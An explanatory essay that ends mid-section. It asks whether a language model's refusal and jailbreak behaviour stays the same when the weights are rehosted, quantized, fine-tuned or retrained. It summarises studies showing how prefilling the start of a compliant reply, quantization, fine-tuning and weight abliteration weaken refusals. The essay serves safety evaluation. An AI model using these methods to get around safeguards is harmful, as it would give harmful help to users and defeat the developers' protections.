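# Can a model's safety behaviour be reproduced from documentation without retesting?

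## What would it mean to reproduce a model's safety behaviour?

An AI model's safety behaviour is how often it fails across many risky situations, and on which inputs. Developers measure it by giving the model harmful or tricky requests and counting the bad answers, and many publish some account of the results. Other organisations that host the model, modify it, or train similar models then have to decide how far the original results still apply.

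Suppose company A has trained a language model and licenses it to company B. B receives the model files, instructions for running them and a safety report in which A states that the model gave harmful help on 2% of A's test prompts. B's engineers could have the model running by the evening, but a full safety assessment of their own would take weeks. Should B test the model again, given that it has the same files A tested?

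In 2025, Microsoft ran its own safety tests on Grok 4 before offering it through its Azure cloud, although the model's developer, xAI, already had a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, the company ran a suite of safety tests and offered the model with a content filter on by default. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that the model was less aligned than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold in the same way, with lower scores on safety benchmarks. Microsoft advised customers to run their own evaluations before using it in production. Because Microsoft compared Grok 4 with rival models and not with xAI's figures, the results are not evidence that the model's behaviour changed when it was moved to Azure.

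### How a model comes to refuse

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine these probabilities. A program then draws one token, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of picking unlikely ones.

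Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone may download, was pretrained on trillions of tokens and that its training run took 2.1 million hours of processor time. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical public recipe, in which the model first imitates example answers, including answers to harmful requests, and then learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

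Pretraining and post-training both involve randomness. Pretraining starts from random weights and takes its data in random order. A seed is a number that fixes such choices so that others can repeat them. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the post-training seed set only the order of the examples. Even runs with the same seed can produce different models, because graphics processors do not always perform the same arithmetic in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow over a long run.

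A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks follow templates. One set in the same study has 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates.

Sampling complicates reproduction because a model can refuse a request and then grant it when asked again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt twenty times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. On 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, a single answer at temperature 1.0 agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. Failure on a prompt is therefore safer to treat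 as a rate than as a yes or no.

### Four kinds of transfer

Company B may run A's weights. What the model learned then stays the same, but the serving setup changes: the software, numerical precision, prompt format, system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), sampling settings and any filters.

B may instead adapt the weights, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on B's own examples. Fine-tuning preserves most of what the model learned, but it changes the weights slightly differently each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) addresses whether a safety score repeats when two fine-tuning runs differ only in their random seed.

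If A gives B its training recipe (the data, code, settings and order of steps), B can repeat the training from scratch, but B doesn't get A's learned numbers.

In the loosest form of transfer, B receives only a behavioural specification, a document stating how a model should behave, such as a constitution or model spec. B then trains a different model to follow it, perhaps with other data and another architecture. Developers do something similar in-house whenever they apply existing policies to a new model. For example, OpenAI designed the gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default, although they are not copies of the models behind ChatGPT.

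A model's provider, adapter, hosting service and application developer tend to be different organisations. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, separates these four roles in its map of the open-model supply chain. One model can pass through all four, and the application developer may read only the provider's safety report.

### What the paperwork holds

Each thing that A can hand over, an artefact in the vocabulary used here, answers some of B's questions and is silent on others.

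| Artefact | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine output probabilities | A's system prompt, sampling settings and filters; any record of how the model behaves |
| Training recipe | Data, code, settings, order of steps, perhaps the seeds | The accidents of A's particular run; know-how that nobody wrote down |
| Behavioural specification | The behaviour A intended | How often the model meets the intention; how to get it there |
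| Evaluation log | Prompts, outputs, settings and scores from A's tests | Prompts that nobody tried; results for any other model or serving setup |
| Safety report | Summary figures and A's conclusions | Most of the individual prompts and answers |

Real bundles are less complete than the one in the table. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on a model named Evon, reports that the developers record, alongside the public weights, identifiers for the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the chat template, the evaluation code version, and the decoding settings. This is a lot by the field's standards, but the developers do not plan to release the base model or the intermediate checkpoints, so a recipient can run or adapt the finished model but cannot redo its post-training from the original starting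 point.

Chang and colleagues released their code, their models' weights and a label for every prompt, but not the models' responses. An automatic judge had labelled the responses, and by its count the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time. An audit of the judge's labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Someone who has only the labels cannot repeat that audit without generating new responses.

Evaluation logs can also become outdated, because providers may change the weights behind a model's name without notice. For this reason, the evaluation study *aiXamine* (2026), which tested commercial models through an online service, recorded the model identifiers and final test dates. Often there is also little earlier evaluation to rely on. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families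 of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

### Three standards of success

Suppose B does test its copy. What result would count as having reproduced A's safety behaviour?

The strictest standard is that the same prompt gives the same text. With sampling switched on, a model can give different text each time it runs the same prompt, so the standard makes sense only for the underlying probabilities or for text produced at temperature zero. Even at temperature zero, Larsen found that the judge's verdict changed across repeated runs for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of processor arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

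A much weaker standard is the same average failure rate. If A's report gives 2% and B measures 2%, B has matched it. An intermediate standard, which is easy to overlook, is the same failures on the same inputs. An invented test of ten harmful prompts, with one answer to each, shows how much the failures can differ even when the average is the same.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Failure rate |
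|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | refuses | refuses | **fails** | refuses | refuses | refuses | **fails** | refuses | refuses | refuses | 20% |
| B's model | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | **fails** | refuses | refuses | refuses | **fails** | refuses | 20% |

Both models fail on two of the ten prompts, but on entirely different ones. Suppose B reads A's log and builds a filter that blocks prompts 3 and 7. B's model already refused those prompts, so its failure rate is still 20%, even though B believes it has dealt with the problem.

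Researchers often measure this kind of agreement by correlating the two models' failures prompt by prompt. A correlation of 1 means the failure rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For the table above, the correlation is −0.25, although the averages are identical. If one model failed exactly half as often as the other on every prompt, the correlation would be 1 but the averages would differ. Supporting a claim of "same failures on the same inputs" therefore requires both the correlation and the failure rates.

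In practice, ten prompts would be too few to prove anything. If two models each failed on two of the ten at random, they would have no failed prompts in common in 28 out of 45 cases, or about 62% of the time. Chang and colleagues used 3,212 jailbreak prompts with twenty responses to each, and corrected the correlations for the remaining sampling noise.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) found that Mistral Nemo 12B complied with 100% of requests for surveillance designs and 26.7% of requests for help with trafficking. A test divided evenly between the two topics would put its compliance at about 63%. With nine surveillance prompts for every trafficking prompt, the figure would be 93%, and with the proportions reversed, 34%. Bugaud found the same ordering of topics in five closed commercial models, including GPT-5.2, though they complied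 less overall. So if B's customers ask about different things from A's testers, A's 2% may be accurate but a poor guide to the compliance rate B will see.

### Three answers for company B

The simplest answer is that good records are enough. If B runs the same weights with the same settings, it has the same output probabilities that A had, so A's results already apply to B's model. Hardly anyone defends this in print as a general rule. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against the underlying assumption that safety belongs to the model itself, and they remark that the field finds this assumption too obvious to state.

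The answer has some merit where A has tested for the worst that a recipient could do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, for biological and cyber tasks, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability. That limit could hold for many later users, whatever they do to the weights, but it applies to what the model can do, not to what it refuses. OpenAI expects that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and it warns that some recipients will need extra safeguards to match the protections around its own hosted models. The EU Code of Practice also allows limited reliance on records, through a procedure for comparing a model with an already accepted "safe reference model".

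Developers of open-weight models tend towards a second answer, which is to combine records with a short check. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found that outside hosts were getting different benchmark scores from the same weights, often because they had set the sampling parameters wrongly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests Moonshot created in response, which any host can run to compare its results with Moonshot's own. The full workflow took about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one part, which replays the official prompts on the host's copy and compares its calls to outside tools with the official baseline. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* offers a similar check, in which an implementation is probably correct if it produces no invalid requests and passes more than 90% of the tool-calling tests.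 Matching the published benchmark scores adds further assurance.

Both checks cover mathematics, tool calls, image handling and coding, and OpenAI's also covers health questions, but neither tests refusals. B therefore has to assume a copy that passes these tests also refuses correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a fault in the arithmetic, but less so if B has left out A's system prompt or a filter, which could change what the model refuses without affecting its mathematics. A short check could include harmful prompts, but the dispute would then be about how many to include.

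The most demanding answer is that each new model or serving setup needs its own full tests. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, so the safety case for a self-driving car covers particular roads and speed limits, whereas work on frontier AI usually assesses the model apart from any application. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate why context matters with a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email has no access to the page, so nobody can say whether writing it was safe without knowing the setting. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions for content that is harmful in any setting. They want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, and they don't conclude that everyone should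 rerun the model's tests. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of this but objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

Companies that host other people's models often ask customers to test them further. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a page for a model made by Meta, calls for additional testing on data from the intended use before deployment. Chang and colleagues write that even a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, a deliberate search for prompts that make the model behave unsafely. Their largest models had one billion parameters because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs of the same recipe. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, each extra run would take roughly 2.1 million processor-hours before safety testing could begin.

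## Do the same weights stay as safe when another organisation runs or adapts them?

If company B runs company A's weights on the same tokens at the same numerical precision, it gets the same probabilities as A, apart from small rounding differences.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model gave the same 100 replies when run twice from the same weights at temperature zero. Running the models in a second serving program changed their rates of harmful replies by 2.5 and 0.8 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. An exact copy in a closely matched setup can therefore keep the original's safety behaviour. But B has its own product, customers and hardware, so it will rarely have a reason to match A's setup exactly.

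### Settings that do not come with the weights

The software that serves a chat model wraps the user's message in a template, with markers that show where each turn begins, and often puts a system prompt in front. Small differences in this wrapping are easy to miss. Llama's default template includes a date, for example, and Kaya had to fix the date to keep the runs comparable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, list the template, the system prompt and the wording of the request among the factors that earlier researchers had found to affect benchmark scores. Larsen used each model's default template and no system prompt, so those results may not apply to a product with a long system prompt.

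One of Kaya's tests illustrates how much the format can matter. The software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and the model continued from there. Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with the harmful requests without those tokens, but when they were added, an automatic judge counted 18.0% of its replies as harmful, although the weights were the same. Kaya points out that this is not a realistic attack by someone who holds the weights, because that person could train the refusals away instead. It is more relevant to a hosting company, which decides whether customers may write the opening of a reply. If A's hosted version didn't allow this and B's does, A's figures are of little use for judging how B's customers could misuse the model.

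Filters are separate programs that block risky prompts or answers, and they matter most when A reports only one figure for the whole system. In an invented example, A's model gives harmful help on 8% of test prompts and A's output filter blocks three-quarters of those answers, so A reports 2%. B runs the same weights without the filter and gets 8%. B's copy is faithful, but B could have predicted the 8% only if A had also published the figure for the model alone.

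Sampling temperature, by contrast, can leave the average almost unchanged while making individual answers less predictable. In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, the verdict varied between seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range rose to 12.6% to 23.6%. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the text may have become too incoherent to be much help.

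Many of the changed verdicts were also less alarming than a switch from refusal to full compliance. Across all temperatures, the verdict changed at least once on an average of 24.9% of prompts, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed, which was true of 89% of the 112 copyright requests but none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

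For B, the practical risk is that a user repeats a prompt until the model complies. Larsen estimated that half of the prompts a model had fully answered at least once would need no more than about two attempts to get a compliant answer. If B tests each prompt only once, it will miss some of these failures.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Larsen found that the same prompt often produced different text across runs even at temperature zero, where the output should be identical. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

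The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

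Thinking Machines argues that the order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish their work isn't the main cause of varying outputs. The calculation that produces a token usually has no step in which that order matters, and multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. Engineers often blame the finishing order because it can be unpredictable, which can change the order in which the cores' results are added up.

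The same request can get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, even though no information passes between users. To save time, a server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. If the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums by itself. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts afterwards. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

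Most of these differences have no visible effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the model's next token changes only if the difference is larger than the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. Even a changed token, such as "that" instead of "the", may leave a correct answer correct. But a different token early in a reply can change everything that follows. The paper also reports that the batch size, the number of processors and the processor version can all change responses at temperature zero, and the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

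Batch conditions seem to have a small effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters the same prompts under different batch conditions. The automatic safety verdict changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate cases by hand and accepted 17 as real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal counted as a change. The review lowered the estimate to about 0.16%, but that figure depends on one reviewer's judgement.

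In a wider test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes in the other direction by 159 to 81, so batching did not make these models less safe overall. Models whose text varied more between batch conditions also tended to vary more in their refusals, with a correlation of 0.91. B could therefore use unstable text as an easily checked warning sign.

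Larsen's range of 5% to 12% at temperature zero is much higher, but it reflects more than batching. Larsen compared five runs of each prompt, separated partial help from full compliance, and used an inconsistent automatic judge. In 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to a prompt, the judge gave those replies differing labels. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the model's 81 changed verdicts at temperature zero. The real number could be higher, because this check works only when all five replies match exactly.

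Operators can remove the batch effect by using batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, and batch-invariant ones add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a verdict had seemed to change. The change reappeared in 22 of them with ordinary kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the same idea in the serving program SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, reports that this approach slows inference substantially and suggests that the slowdown may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

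A and B could still use such a mode to compare their copies, then switch to faster kernels for customers. The switch would probably change few refusals in the small models tested here. Frontier models may differ because they run across many processors and often reason at length before they answer, but none of these experiments measured refusals in a frontier model.

### What quantization does to refusals

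Quantization changes the weights themselves, whereas batching only changes how intermediate results are rounded. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantizing them to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, so the model can run on a laptop or a cheaper server.

Suppose the weights in one small group run from −0.30 to 0.45. A 4-bit copy has sixteen evenly spaced values across that range, 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. An 8-bit copy has 256 values, about 0.003 apart, so its error is at most about 0.0015. The software repeats this for every group and stores each group's scale to convert the short codes back into numbers. More elaborate methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model and use the results to decide how to round. Kaya notes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with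 a single command, and that people usually check only capability afterwards.

Recent studies disagree about how quantization affects safety, but the four described here, like Kaya, all found some copies that behaved much like the original and others that did not. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports five linguists' ratings of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,067 risky questions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compares three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in English, Korean and Arabic. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) concentrates on one 4-billion-parameter model, with 300 prompts per test. The widest comparison, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), covers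 six models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

| Study | A copy with little change | A copy with a larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit (QUIK): unsafe answers from 7.4% to 7.8% | Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit (QUIP#): unsafe answers from 7.4% to 13.5% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit (GPTQ), in English: safe answers from 87.1% to 87.0% | The same copy in Arabic: safe answers from 81.4% to 72.3% |
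| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 8-bit: compliance with harmful requests from 14.7% to 13.3% | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit: compliance with deceptive requests from 42.7% to 53.7% |
| Kadadekar | Six models, about 5-bit (Q5_K_M): refusal rates within 2.7 points of the baseline | Llama 3.2 1B, 4-bit (GPTQ): refusals down by 68 points |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit: no significant change | Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit: compliance with jailbreaks from 45.0% to 34.8% |

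Precision explains part of the pattern. The 8-bit copies mostly stayed close to the originals, while losses were common at 2 bits. Kaya recommends 8 bits wherever there is enough memory. However, Al Hakim and colleagues found that SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds the values passing through the model, made Gemma 7B produce irrelevant or invalid text.

Most of the disagreement is about 4-bit copies. No 4-bit method is reliably the safest, even among models of similar size. Using an automatic judge, Kharinaev and colleagues found that QUIK was the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama 3.1 8B but the least safe for Mistral 7B, where it reduced the share of safe answers from 84.8% to 76.4%.

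The result also depends on the choice of test. If B had tested the GPTQ copy of Qwen 2.5 7B only in English, it would have seen almost no change and missed a nine-point loss in Arabic. Small samples can also mislead. In Agnihotri and colleagues' test of harmful requests, the original model complied with 44 of 300, an ordinary 4-bit copy with 57 and an AWQ copy with 33. Differences of about a dozen prompts could easily be chance. The increase on deceptive requests, from 128 to 161, is harder to attribute to chance.

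Damage to a copy can also make its safety score misleading. When Agnihotri and colleagues reduced the precision of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 4 bits, its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of its responses were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3%. Some of the apparent loss of safety may just be broken text that no longer looks like a refusal.

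Kaya's experiments offer an explanation for why 4-bit results vary so much. Kaya tested whether the direction of the change is a property of the model, so that any disturbance of that size would push a given model the same way. The experiments used altered versions of the real rounding error from each 4-bit copy. Some versions shuffled the positions of the errors, others replaced them with random noise of the same size, one reversed the sign of every error, and two more halved or doubled the errors.

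The shuffled and random versions moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated direction of the change, and making the error larger made the change larger. The direction therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding, so two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently, and B can learn little about one by testing the other.

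Results for Llama 3.2 3B fit this account. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of the model refused 23 and 21 points less often than the baseline. In Kaya's jailbreak test, an AWQ copy complied about as often as the original and a GPTQ copy complied 5 points less often. The two studies used different prompts, so rounding may not fully explain the difference between their results, but "a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B" is too vague to support a claim about the copy's refusals.

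A fall in compliance isn't always an improvement. The standard 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was no more compliant with ordinary jailbreaks, but when the software supplied the start of a compliant reply, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. In a sample of replies that Kaya labelled personally, the increase was 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

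B should also be careful about using A's list of failed prompts, because a copy can match A's average rates and still fail on different prompts. Kaya's 8-bit copies had no significant change in their average rates, but in the test with a supplied opening, the verdict changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. Many replies were close to the border between refusing and complying, so a small change to an early token could change the verdict.

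### Does preserved quality predict preserved safety?

B will probably check a quantized copy's general performance anyway. If good performance also meant that the copy had kept the original's refusals, Moonshot's and OpenAI's checks for hosts, which test skills such as mathematics and tool use, would provide some evidence about safety too.

Kadadekar tested whether quality scores could stand in for safety tests across 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine, quality fell by no more than two points from the baseline, while refusals fell by at least ten points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit. In the most striking case, the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies were among the nine. Kadadekar also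 compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. For every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so no general rule could convert a quality score into a safety score.

Kaya reached a similar conclusion using a different measure of quality, the likelihood that a copy assigned to the original model's harmless replies. The version of Llama 3.2 3B with half the real rounding error scored almost the same as the original on this measure, but its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. MXFP4, the 4-bit format that reduced this likelihood most in every model, had no significant effect on how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested a model above about 7 billion parameters.

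A model can lose its refusals without scoring any lower on a test of safety knowledge. Kharinaev and colleagues included an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights had been edited to remove the internal pattern behind refusals. Human raters judged 37.0% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. Yet both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can pick out the safe answer.

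The shortcut would have worked for Kadadekar's copies at roughly 5 to 8 bits, none of which kept stable quality while refusing far less often. But B would have needed to check the precision to know this, because the dangerous copies also had good quality scores. Larger size may also help. Al Hakim and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. The 68-point fall in a 1-billion-parameter model may therefore greatly overstate the risk for a frontier model, although this is inferred from smaller models.

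A check aimed at refusals looks more promising than a general quality score. Kadadekar developed one that measures how much the wording of a model's refusals changes after quantization. It flagged all ten worrying copies for full testing and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized copies. However, Kadadekar set the threshold using the same copies and warns that B would have to recalibrate it for another serving setup. The check also requires B to run harmful prompts, so it is a shorter form of safety testing and cannot replace it.

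B could try to protect the refusals during quantization instead. Al Hakim and colleagues estimated which weights mattered most for safety and fairness and kept those at 16 bits. In Korean, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary AWQ copy and 66.1% for the protected one. The drawback was that the method left 60% of the weights uncompressed, for an average of about 11 bits per weight. The protected copy was so much safer than the original that A's results would no longer have described it. B would have good reason to prefer it, but would need new tests to know how it behaved.

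### When the recipient trains the model further

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning is meant to change how the model behaves. B might want it to answer questions about insurance or follow a house style, with no intention of changing its refusals. Earlier experiments reviewed by Fraser and colleagues found that refusals can weaken anyway. In one, training on general instruction data made Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo give more harmful answers. In another, training on primary-school mathematics problems weakened the refusals of Llama 2 7B. Deliberate attempts to remove refusals can be much more thorough. One team trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on harmful examples, which cut the models' refusal rate on unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

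Fraser and colleagues tested how repeatable accidental damage is. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two popular question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from versions of each dataset without safety-related questions. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each pairing of model and dataset, they repeated the training with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data.

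They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score was the share of requests that the model fulfilled, according to an automatic judge. Fine-tuning raised the average score substantially for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, one seed scored 0.73 and another 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests between models with the same starting weights, data and settings. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.7, so the gap includes some randomness from generation as well as from training.

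If B fine-tunes a model, tests it and then runs the same training again, the first test may therefore be a poor guide to the second model. B could easily end up retraining, for example after losing a checkpoint or updating its software. A single run can also mislead B about the effect of settings such as temperature. Across the five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that someone with only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

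Fraser and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the damage came from the examples or from the training process itself. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions, replaced the original answers with ones from Llama-3.2-1B, and trained that same model on them, again with five seeds. The harmfulness scores were much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the original after one pass, although it became slightly less safe with further training. Because the procedure was otherwise the same, the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers probably caused most of the damage.

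The control suggests that B could limit the loss by making the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway. But B fine-tunes to make the model do something new, and Fraser and colleagues didn't test whether a model could learn a useful new task this way without losing its refusals. The format of the examples may also matter, since one study in their review found that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage.

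These results call for caution because it is unclear how much refusal training the starting models had to lose. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the plain pretrained versions. This affects the size of the loss more than the spread between seeds. The harmfulness score also counts every fulfilled request equally, so two models with the same score could differ a good deal in how harmful their text is. Among the hate-speech requests that the models fulfilled, Mistral's answers became more toxic with fine-tuning, while the toxicity of Llama's answers changed much less.

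It is uncertain how far the seed effect extends to frontier models. OpenAI fine-tuned a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, but it did so to find the limit of the model's dangerous capabilities, not to measure how refusals vary from run to run. Fraser and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, but had too little control over its training process to compare the results directly with those of the open models.

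## Does repeating the training recipe produce the same safety behaviour?

In experiments on small models, repeating a training recipe gives a roughly similar failure rate, but the new model fails on a noticeably different set of prompts. Suppose company A keeps its weights but gives company B its full training recipe, and B trains a model from scratch with the same data, code and settings. The experiments suggest that A's safety results would describe B's model only in part, even if the two models match on ordinary tests of ability.

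### Why one recipe can give many models

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, including (3, 7) and (5, 5). Anyone who checks only the sum cannot tell them apart, although x − y is −4 for the first and 0 for the second.

Training a model is a similar problem with millions or billions of unknowns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but the developer sets it aside for testing. Because the process doesn't favour any of these models, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

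Two models trained in the same way can have different faults, so flaws in the training data, which people often blame, don't fully explain why models fail in the real world. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's accuracy on the standard test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

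Individual answers varied even more than the averages. Two of these classifiers typically disagreed on 16% of the standard images, but on 51% of a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The same paper reports similar effects in medical imaging and in language models, where the seed changed how much a model relied on gender stereotypes.

A jailbreak alters a harmful request roughly as pixelation alters an image. Two models that have learned to refuse plain harmful requests equally well may still respond differently when someone hides the request in a role-play. The 2020 paper could not show whether this happens, because none of its models had learned to refuse requests.

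### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on refusals. They started from DataDecide, a collection of small language models released by Ai2, a non-profit research institute. DataDecide covers 25 data recipes, each a source of text plus choices about filtering, removing duplicates and mixing. For each recipe, Ai2 had pretrained three models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the three differed only in their seed.

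This gave Chang and colleagues 75 base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They post-trained each one with two different seeds, producing 150 models. All of them received the same safety training from Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe also from Ai2.

Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times, for about 9.6 million answers across all models. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was a refusal, which gave every model a failure rate on every prompt. The study correlated these rates between pairs of models.

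| Pair of models | What they share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | The pretraining run, the data recipe and the safety training | 0.984 |
| Same recipe, new run | The data recipe and the safety training | 0.811 |
| Different recipe | The safety training only | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining with a new seed lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Each change lowered the correlation for all 25 recipes.

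Even the correlation of 0.779 partly reflects tendencies that nearly all the models share, such as refusing the bluntest requests and giving way to the strongest jailbreak templates. For prompts that combine a template with a harmful request, Chang and colleagues estimated the average effect of each template and each request, then subtracted both to isolate how a model handled particular combinations. On this measure, same-run pairs still correlated at 0.946, but the correlation fell to 0.421 for same-recipe pairs and 0.365 for different-recipe pairs. B's model would therefore share A's broad weaknesses much more reliably than A's specific ones.

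### Correcting for sampling noise

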